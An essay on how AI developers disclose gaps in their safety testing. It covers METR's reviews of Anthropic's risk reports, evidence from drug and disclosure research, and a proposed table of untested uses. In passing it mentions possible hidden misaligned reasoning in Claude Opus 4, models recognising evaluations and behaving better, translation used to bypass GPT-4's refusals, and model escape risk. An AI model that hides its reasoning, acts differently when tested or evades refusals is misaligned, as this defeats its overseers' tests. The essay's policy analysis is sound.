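OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied that they couldn't do so yet. But o3 did well on all four of the biology tests that OpenAI reported, and matched or beat human experts on three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results weren't enough to show that o3 could already help novices, or what score would have been.

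Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but the smaller Sonnet 4 did not. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable, which is a weak argument because a model can be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

Stein-Perlman also noticed that a limitation statement had disappeared. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one set of biology tests had become too easy for its models and that it no longer considered the set valid for ruling out danger. In its next report, on Claude 4, Anthropic used the tests again without repeating the warning, so readers had to go back to the earlier report to find it.

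His other complaint was that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, though Anthropic said the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, since companies published too little for a systematic study, so they don't show how often reported scores are far too low.

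Stein-Perlman's criticism fits the reports of 2026 less well. OpenAI treats all its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, so it now needs evidence that its safeguards work and no longer has to explain why good test scores don't imply a dangerous ability. In its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained its reasoning at length, including its reliance on a survey of 16 employees to judge the model's ability to do AI research. Google's 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon seems closer to the reports Stein-Perlman criticized, since Mowshowitz often couldn't tell what its scores meant.

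A company's argument may still be bad when it is set out in full, but outsiders can then say what is wrong with it, as METR did with the employee survey.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk, usually with access to material the public can't see. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

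In its first review of this kind, METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It disagreed with one assumption, because it thought Opus 4 might be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR (March 2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly but had reasoned weakly in several places.

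METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered the employee survey, followed in May. It cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get accurate estimates from such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job. If a model doubled every researcher's speed but couldn't replace any of them, all 16 employees could truthfully say that it couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, even though the company was already developing new models much faster.

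Anthropic planned to change its report, so METR published one review of the 27 April version and another that accounted for the expected changes. By then, Anthropic had released the more capable Mythos Preview to some customers, and neither review applied to that model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. At the top, they called their review "relatively lightweight" and said they had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. This is reassuring about the published review, but a company with a veto can also stop the most critical reviews from appearing, and readers might never learn that they existed.

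### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's most important disagreement with Anthropic is over how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Whether it has reached that threshold matters because, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

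In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

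In the public version, Anthropic ruled out a factor of 2 or more, but the private version amounts to "cannot rule out". Anthropic's best guess was below 2 in both, and it may have been right, but people who read only the public version could not know that the company thought a factor of 2 or more was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

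METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two organisations therefore disagree mainly about whether Anthropic should have said that this might have happened.

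On the same day, METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewing employees.

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's August report, private version | Just below 2, plausibly above |
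| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement for October | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Outsiders who studied only the public models could not have reproduced METR's figure.

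METR calculated the factor of 1.9 by comparing how fast Anthropic's models improved on an index of benchmarks before and after October 2025. For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 since, the factor would be 1.9. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in this example were 12 points a year, the factor would fall to about 1.6. Because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, it may also exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work.

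The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2, so the benchmark scores don't settle whether Anthropic had reached a doubling by October. The scores are even weaker evidence about July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training two of the unreleased models between August and October, after the period the August report covered.

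In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered without much thought and because making employees faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but called this figure very uncertain. Readers can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported some disagreements among its staff, as STREAM asks developers to do.

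The arrangement resembles the one McCaslin and colleagues recommend for sensitive details, in which an outside body sees the evidence and reports on it publicly. It worked fairly well for the August report, because METR could tell the public that Anthropic's wording was too confident. It works less well for the 80% figure, because METR was uncertain how to interpret the evidence and other experts might have reached a different number.

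Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day METR published. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable ground for withholding an explanation of what caused the speed-up, but a much weaker one for omitting the sentence about possibly exceeding a factor of 2 from the August report, since that sentence contains no technical detail.

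McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it had. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that this was her own reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against that policy.

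## Do limitation statements change what readers and companies do?

When people learn what is not known about a product, some choose differently. The best evidence comes from experiments with drug information, because few researchers have run similar experiments with AI documents. Companies have mixed incentives to disclose gaps in their evidence. Many people don't treat silence as a warning sign, so a company with awkward gaps can often do better by not mentioning them.

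### One sentence about a new drug

Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) describes an online randomized trial that Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, ran with 2,944 American adults. Participants first chose between a cholesterol drug that had reduced heart attacks and one that had only lowered cholesterol. Cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of the harm patients care about. Participants then chose between a new heartburn drug and one that the FDA had approved eight years earlier.

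For each choice, one group got no explanation. Another read a short explanation, such as "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs". A third was advised, for example, to ask for a drug with a longer track record.

| What participants chose | No explanation | Explanation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| The older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
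| To ask for the better-supported cholesterol drug if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |

Without an explanation, 41% chose the cholesterol drug with weaker evidence and 66% chose the newer heartburn drug. The explanation reduced each of these shares by about three-tenths. Adding advice made no further difference to either choice, so participants seem to have worked out for themselves what the gap in the evidence meant.

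*Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) reports that 39% of participants initially thought the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs. A quarter thought it approved only drugs without serious side effects. The explanations may have worked partly by correcting these false beliefs. People who assume that a company has tested its chatbot on every kind of user might respond to limitation statements in the same way.

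The choices were hypothetical, and each participant had a better-supported drug to switch to. A headteacher who reads that a homework assistant has no safety results in Portuguese may not know of another assistant that has them, in which case the statement is less useful to her.

Missing evidence of a benefit doesn't mean there is no benefit. Schwartz and Woloshin gave the example of the cholesterol drugs Zetia and Vytorin, whose sales reached $1.8 billion in 2007 before a study found no clinical benefit. Years later, a much larger trial found that Vytorin modestly reduced heart attacks and strokes. In 2007, a doctor could accurately have told patients that nobody knew yet whether the drugs had a clinical benefit.

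### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Companies and public bodies often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this, with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read that about 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

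The table combines the results of the four experiments. It shows how much other readers differed from people who read only the figure, in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Effect on readers | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people behind it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

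The verbal statement reduced trust in the figure much more than the range did. This may be because the statement set no limit on the error, so readers could imagine the error was larger than it was. A developer who writes that a safety score "may not be fully accurate" could therefore lose more trust than one who gives a confidence interval.

Wording can also be too weak to have any effect. When van der Bles and colleagues added only the word "estimated", readers did not think the figure was any less certain. Readers also found the figure about equally uncertain whether its range was half or twice the original width. A developer should therefore give readers something to compare a range with. For example, "The upper limit on harmful answers is 10% in Portuguese and 0.3% in English" is easier to interpret than the 10% alone.

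The researchers also tried a range in a real article on the BBC News website, which said unemployment had risen to 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The 1,531 readers noticed the uncertainty, but it did not reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

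Older studies were less encouraging. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several experiments, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An organisation that gives ranges will probably lose some readers' trust.

All these experiments concerned the margin of error around a figure. Most limitation statements instead concern the quality of the evidence, such as the fact that a test left out children. Van der Bles and colleagues call this indirect uncertainty and say researchers still need to study how people respond to it. A developer can't express "we tested no conversations longer than ten messages" as a range, so the effect of such a disclosure on trust may be closer to that of the verbal statement.

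Readers may also be right to lose trust. If a company claims its chatbot is safe for everyone and then admits it tested the chatbot only with adults, parents should trust the claim less.

### Warnings about chatbots

Most chatbot users see only a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with more detailed warnings about using chatbots for health information, in an experiment with 500 American adults. All participants saw the same five sample conversations. A group of 116 got only the usual warning at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first read a set of cards, each describing one risk and showing an example of a bad answer.

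The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Some participants also read an explanation of how language models work and why this leads to mistakes, but any further drop in trust was too small to distinguish from chance.

Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot, but average confidence fell slightly, from 3.97 to 3.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who knew more about AI were more confident if they had read the cards, while people who disliked analytical thinking were less confident if they had read them. The cards reduced trust most among people who knew little about AI, who had trusted chatbots more than anyone else.

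The effect also depended on the task. After reading the cards, people were less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions or for help living with a condition. For emotional companionship, they preferred the chatbot with or without the cards. This is worrying because developers have little evidence about the effects of prolonged use. However, a search engine offers little companionship, and people might have answered differently if the alternative had been a friend.

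The experiment can't show whether the detail in the cards mattered or only the amount of attention they required, because the comparison group had no cards to read. It also didn't measure whether people made better decisions, and the cards described known failures of chatbots rather than gaps in testing. Nobody seems to have tested whether a sentence such as "we sent no requests in Portuguese" changes which assistant a school buys.

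*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) offers a little evidence on what professionals like to read. It compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system with a full report. Software developers gave the card an average of 67 out of 100 for usability and the report 59. Compliance experts gave them 69 and 58. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. The scores suggest that few people will read about a gap mentioned only late in a long report, but they don't show whether readers noticed what was missing.

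### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should assume the worst when a seller says nothing. If buyers do this, nearly every seller has a reason to disclose.

Suppose three companies sell homework assistants, and each has tested how safely its product behaves in long conversations. One got good results, one middling and one bad. A school that knew the results would pay €30 per pupil for the good assistant, €20 for the middling one and €10 for the bad one. Each company can publish or withhold its results, but can't fake them.

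| Companies keeping quiet | What a school pays a quiet company | Who would gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All three | €20, the average | The good one, which would get €30 |
| Middling and bad | €15 | The middling one, which would get €20 |
| Bad | €10 | Nobody |

The school can eventually identify the bad assistant from its company's silence. If all readers reasoned this way, developers would hardly need to write limitation statements. For example, a headteacher who saw results only for English and Spanish would assume the developer had no good results for Portuguese.

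The argument depends on disclosure being cheap. Suppose it costs €6 per pupil to have an outside laboratory confirm the results. The good company still publishes, because it keeps €24 of its €30, which is more than the €20 it would get by keeping quiet. The middling company would keep only €14 by publishing, but gets €15 by keeping quiet, so it doesn't publish and the school can't tell it from the bad one.

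The school must also know that the company has results to publish. Suppose there are two good companies, two middling ones and two bad ones, and only one company in each pair has run the test. The good and middling companies that know their results publish them. The other four publish nothing, and their assistants are worth €17.50 on average. The company that knows its assistant is bad gets this price instead of €10, because the school can't tell it apart from a company that never ran the test. Kevin Bankston had the same difficulty with the missing results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

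### What people make of silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people are sceptical enough by having volunteers play a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, but the sender earned more for a high one.

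If Grossman and Milgrom were right about how people reason, receivers would assume that a silent sender had a 1, and senders would report every higher number. In the experiment, senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, so those who withheld low numbers generally had good reason to expect a benefit.

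Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback. AI customers rarely get such feedback. For example, a school that buys an assistant with no safety results in Portuguese may never find out what the assistant told a pupil in Portuguese at home.

Sellers also withhold information in real markets. Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000). Before nutrition labels became compulsory, low-fat dressings had them and many fattier ones did not. Once labels were required, the fattiest dressings lost sales. Shoppers evidently cared about fat, but many had not realized that a dressing without a label was likely to be high in it.

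It is harder to show that compulsory disclosure makes products safer. Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades from 1998, and Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found that this result did not hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

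### Warnings that fit every company

Publicly traded American companies have had to list their main risks in annual reports since 2005. A risk factor such as "We depend on our suppliers" is generic, because almost any manufacturer could copy it. An investor can act on a specific one, such as "One factory in Taiwan makes all our chips, and our contract with it ends in March."

In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu used software to calculate the share of words in each company's list of risk factors that named people, places, organisations, dates or amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific lists, and financial analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks. Companies with specific lists may also have had more important news, so the wording may not explain all of the reaction.

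In 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accepted that generic warnings can obscure specific ones. It told companies either to explain how generic risks applied to them or to move those risks to the end of the list, under the heading "General Risk Factors". The same order would suit an AI model card. The developer could list the languages and conversation lengths it did not test before warnings that apply to every chatbot, such as the risk of hallucinations.

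### When disclosure makes advice worse

A company that admits to a weakness may feel freer to exaggerate elsewhere. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found something similar with conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who could examine it closely. Some advisers were paid more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

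Advisers who were paid for high estimates inflated their suggestions, and did so even more when the volunteers knew how the advisers were paid. Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate than those of volunteers who didn't know. Advisers may have felt that it was acceptable to exaggerate to someone who had been warned, or they may have raised their figures because they expected the discount.

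In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) studied a similar coin-jar task in which advisers also had reputations to consider. They warn that compulsory disclosure can worsen the problem, and suggest it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less likely to discipline AI developers on safety, because customers can't count a chatbot's harmful answers to other people as easily as clients can count the coins afterwards.

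AI developers have a conflict of interest whenever they test their own products. If a system card says that the company's tests are imperfect, readers have little information to help them decide how far to discount the results. Anthropic's veto over METR's review left readers with the same difficulty.

Disclosure works better when people can remove the problem they would have to disclose. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more advisers declined when they would have to disclose it. A developer can often remove a gap in its tests. If it must either publish "we sent no requests in Portuguese" or send some, it may send them.

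### Why AI developers stay vague

Competition is probably the strongest commercial reason for a developer not to disclose a gap in its testing. If one company admits that it never tested long conversations and its rival says nothing, customers may prefer the rival, even if the rival didn't test them either. The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that this fear is justified. A rule that makes every developer answer the same questions would remove the disadvantage.

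Documentation may also attract users. Liang and colleagues surveyed model cards on Hugging Face and wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding the cards was moderately associated with more downloads. Users may have liked the instructions more than the limitations, but the added detail doesn't appear to have deterred them.

Company lawyers worry that a stated gap could become evidence in court. Suppose a developer writes that it has not tested its chatbot with teenagers, and a teenager is then harmed. The family's lawyers could cite that sentence to show that the company knew about the gap when it released the product. This risk is real, and a warning does not excuse a badly designed product. But even if the company omits the statement, lawyers may find the gap in its internal records, and a court may then ask why the company didn't warn the public.

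Vague warnings can create legal trouble. In 2021, a US appeals court revived a shareholder lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had warned investors that security flaws could harm its business, without telling them that it had already found one in its social network, Google+. An AI developer that writes "safeguards may sometimes fail" after seeing them fail in half of its long test conversations could face a similar lawsuit.

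The law can also reward specific warnings. Since 1995, American companies have had some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that come with "meaningful cautionary statements". Nelson and Pritchard found in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) that, while disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more risks, updated them more often and described them more readably than other companies. The others improved once disclosure became compulsory. So the threat of lawsuits doesn't have to make companies vague if the law protects candid ones.

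The security argument is strong for a small number of gaps. If a developer announces that its filter for biological weapons doesn't work in a particular language, attackers will know which language to use. The developer should fix the filter first and then disclose the problem, as software companies commonly do with security flaws. If it can't fix the filter quickly, it can name the general category of the gap and have an independent body confirm the details, as STREAM recommends.

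Attackers may soon find such a gap even if it is kept secret. Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's refusals using only Google Translate, and attackers could have done the same. Many other gaps are of no use to an attacker, such as when a developer followed its users for only four weeks or adults wrote all the messages in a test for children.

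## How far can AI reports adopt the practices of medicine?

An AI developer could list missing information much as drug companies do. It would have to carry the list from one version of its model to the next, and testing alone could not fill every gap. Usually, no authority could reject the list and keep the product off the market.

### A table for an invented assistant

Suppose the homework company launches a second product in January 2027, a general chat assistant for adults. The assistant remembers earlier conversations and can work on a user's computer without supervision. The company publishes this table near the top of its system card.

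| Gap | What the company tested | Why safety might differ | Restriction until then | Study and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use over many months | 400 adults for four weeks | People may grow more dependent as the assistant remembers more about them | It deletes its memories of a user after 30 days | 1,500 adults for a year, half with memories kept and half with them deleted; by 1 March 2028 |
| Users under 18 | Nobody under 18 took part | Teenagers may act on risky advice about dieting or dares | Adults only, and no sales to schools | 300 supervised pupils aged 13 to 17 for a term; by 31 July 2027 |
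| Portuguese | 60 requests, with no harmful answers | Nearly all the safety training was in English | On drugs and poisons, it gives only a link to official advice | 3,000 requests by native speakers; by 31 May 2027 |
| Unattended tasks of more than four hours | 200 tasks, none longer than four hours | Small mistakes may build up, and early instructions may drop out of its working memory | It stops after four hours until a person has checked its work | 300 tasks of up to 24 hours on a copy of an office network; by 30 June 2027 |

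The company states what it tested instead of vaguely claiming that the assistant "supports" Portuguese. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often advertise languages without showing that anyone tested the model in them. A reader can also use the number of requests to work out that 60 harmless answers put an upper limit of 5% on the rate of harmful ones.

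A company that has to give a reason why safety might differ can't write sentences such as "results may vary between users", which fit any product. The reason also helps the company design its study. If it worries about stored memories, it should compare users whose stored memories it keeps with users whose stored memories it deletes. But as with the European drug rules, a group that nobody has thought to worry about won't get a row. The company should therefore include an annex that plainly lists everything it didn't test.

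The restriction replaces "use with caution", which leaves users to work out what caution involves. The four-hour stop protects people who have never seen the table.

A company that must name a study and a date can't just write "we are continuing to research this". Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues found an example of such a statement in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, they collected 74 safety claims from the card and worked out which requirements the claims were meant to satisfy. On emotional dependence, they found an intention to do further research but no evidence about how the model behaved.

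The company should also say in advance which result would lift the restriction. For example, it might decide to treat Portuguese like English once the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is below 0.5%. With 3,000 requests, it could find up to eight harmful answers and still meet that standard. A test of 500 requests would be too small, because even if it found no harmful answers, the upper limit would be 0.6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends doing this calculation before a test, so that the developer knows what the results could entitle it to claim.

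The promised study would be the biggest change for many developers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such monitoring of the most capable general models as inconsistent and rarely standardised.

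### When the model changes before the study ends

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) warns against pushing the comparison with drugs too far, because AI systems change through updates and retraining. A drug normally keeps the same active ingredient throughout a five-year study, but the year-long study in the table might begin with one model and end with its second replacement.

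Frequent replacement changes the practice but doesn't defeat it. The company can give each gap a permanent number and carry it into every new card until somebody closes it. The Portuguese gap might have this history:

| Version | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, January 2027 | Open | Only 60 requests tested |
| 1, May 2027 | Closed | Two harmful answers in 3,000 requests |
| 2, September 2027 | Reopened | New underlying model |
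| 2, October 2027 | Closed | One harmful answer in the same number of new requests |

Software companies already track security flaws in a similar way, with public identifiers called CVE numbers. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose similar identifiers for AI safety hazards, which would stay in a system card as a running record. They designed the identifiers for known hazards, but developers could number gaps in the evidence the same way. If Anthropic had numbered the gaps in its evidence, readers would have noticed much more easily that it reused its biology tests in 2025 without repeating an earlier warning about them.

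The company also needs a rule for when a closed gap reopens. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks testers to state obsolescence criteria, meaning the changes after which a result no longer counts, such as substantial retraining, a new component or a new setting. None of the 20 reports examined in the paper, all from 2023 to 2025, included any.

Repeating a drug trial is expensive, but an AI developer can send the same kinds of request to every new version of a model in a few days. Gaps in the languages tested should therefore be fairly easy to keep closed.

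The effects of long use are much harder to study. The company could keep its 1,500 volunteers on the original version for a year, but it would be studying a product that nobody else used and might have to withhold safety fixes from them. It could instead update everyone as usual and record who used which version, but if dependence rose in the ninth month, the researchers might not know which version had caused it. The second study would still be more useful, because anyone who uses the assistant for a year will also go through several versions.

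The study's findings should shape the next version's tests, as *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends for medical AI. Developers don't always have a procedure for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had promised to update its risk categories at least once a year but had not described how a new risk discovered after release would lead to a fresh analysis.

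### When people can use the product for almost anything

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, so a company can compare the patients in its trials with the patients it expects to take the drug. Nobody can make a similar comparison between test uses and actual uses for a model that people use to write poems, plan holidays and operate factory software. The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research group, argues that drug-style review works best for a specific application of AI. It doubts that anyone could identify all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance.

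This rules out a complete list for an underlying model, but the model's developer and the companies that build on it can share the work. The developer can publish what it tested, including the languages, conversation lengths and participants' ages. A company that builds a homework assistant on the model can then check how well those tests match its own pupils and write a table for them. AI Now likewise wants documentation of the underlying model as a minimum, so that others can evaluate the products built on it.

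A general assistant falls between the two. Its developer can't list every use, but it can find out what people mostly use the assistant for and add a row when a new use becomes common. For example, if a tenth of users start asking for legal advice, the developer should say whether it has tested any of the assistant's legal advice.

AI companies can also enforce a limit more directly than drug companies can. A doctor may prescribe a drug to a child even if it isn't approved for children, but an AI company can make the assistant stop after four hours of unattended work. This works only while the company runs the model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, anybody can remove the limit.

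### Attackers and models that recognise tests

Few patients look for ways to make a tablet more dangerous, but some users will try to get past an assistant's safeguards, and they can see from the row on Portuguese where to start. The company should therefore have the restriction on drugs and poisons working before it publishes the row.

Closing a gap also requires more evidence when attackers are involved. The 3,000 requests in Portuguese would not establish an upper limit on how often attackers succeed, so the company would also have to report how hard skilled people had tried to break the safeguards in that language.

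Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem for the table. In drug trials, patients may feel better because they expect to, so researchers often don't tell them whether they received the drug or a placebo. A developer can't reliably hide a test from a model, so the assistant's good behaviour on the copied office network may not carry over to a real office.

For gaps of this kind, the promised study can't be enough to lift the restriction. The company could raise the limit from four hours to eight for a small group of customers, keep backups of their files and have people review what the assistant did. But it would still learn only about tasks of up to eight hours, and the model might notice the reviewers. Some restrictions may have to stay long after the date in the table, with an explanation of why the tests could not settle the question.

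### Who can reject the table?

European regulators review a drug's risk management plan before approval and can ask for another study or refuse to approve the drug. No US federal agency has a comparable role for chatbots. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" within the industry.

The federal proposals concern much larger dangers than gaps in language testing. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so the government could not block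 an assistant merely because nobody had tested it with teenagers.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two other bills before Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, possibly including a duty to publish a table like this one. According to a later summary from one of its sponsors, the bill would let states keep stronger rules.

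The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives reasons not to copy drug approval. It asks who would define "safe" and how long the proof would take, and argues that people also die when delays hold back faster diagnosis or better security for hospitals. It also suggests that an approval process for tools that generate speech might violate the US Constitution. These are arguments against making companies wait for permission, and they are much weaker against requiring companies to publish what they tested.

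Without an authority, a company can still write a good table, but nobody has to object if it doesn't. A large customer can partly fill that role. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that hospitals can use to run AI models on medical scans. The platform won't show a model's results to doctors unless the model has a label stating its intended use, the eligible patients, its results by subgroup, its known failures and the date of its last revalidation. A school authority could similarly refuse to buy an assistant that lacks a completed table, though an individual parent has no such power.

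### Where the table could go

Researchers have proposed several formats for reporting tests, and a developer could adapt them to hold these statements. Two have confusingly similar names.

EvalCards, which Dhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, are short forms that developers fill in themselves. They list the languages tested, then the ability and safety tests with their scores. The sample card for OLMo 2, an openly shared model, lists only English, so a headteacher in Lisbon could quickly see that it reports no tests in Portuguese. But developers report only the tests they ran, and they can explain gaps only in optional footnotes. In the sample, the footnotes explain a prompt and a dataset.

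*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website whose software collects about 102,000 results that other people have published for 5,816 models. The site's pages, called Evaluation Cards, show readers which details are undocumented, such as how a model was prompted. The site gives no grades or pass marks.

For tests in which a model carries out tasks with tools, the fields for the test's plan and limits were blank in every result. A reader would want that information when judging a long unattended task. The field for whether a model or test is still current was empty across the whole site. However, the site can only show what is missing from published results, so it would not reveal that a developer never ran a test involving teenagers.

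Staufer and colleagues' Audit Cards record who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and time they had, who paid them, and who reviewed the work. Testers must also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations, and say when they will repeat the test. Of the 20 reports the researchers examined, 18 mentioned limitations, but only eight discussed them thoroughly, and seven described the testers' access or resources.

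Khuu and colleagues propose diagrams instead of forms. They draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into a claim, the grounds for it and a warrant, which is the reason the grounds support the claim. In the GPT-5 card, the implied claim is that the model is fair, and the only grounds are its score on a test of stereotypes. The warrant would have to be something like "a model that avoids these stereotypes treats people fairly". Writing the warrant down makes it easy to see that it fails for stereotypes the test doesn't cover.

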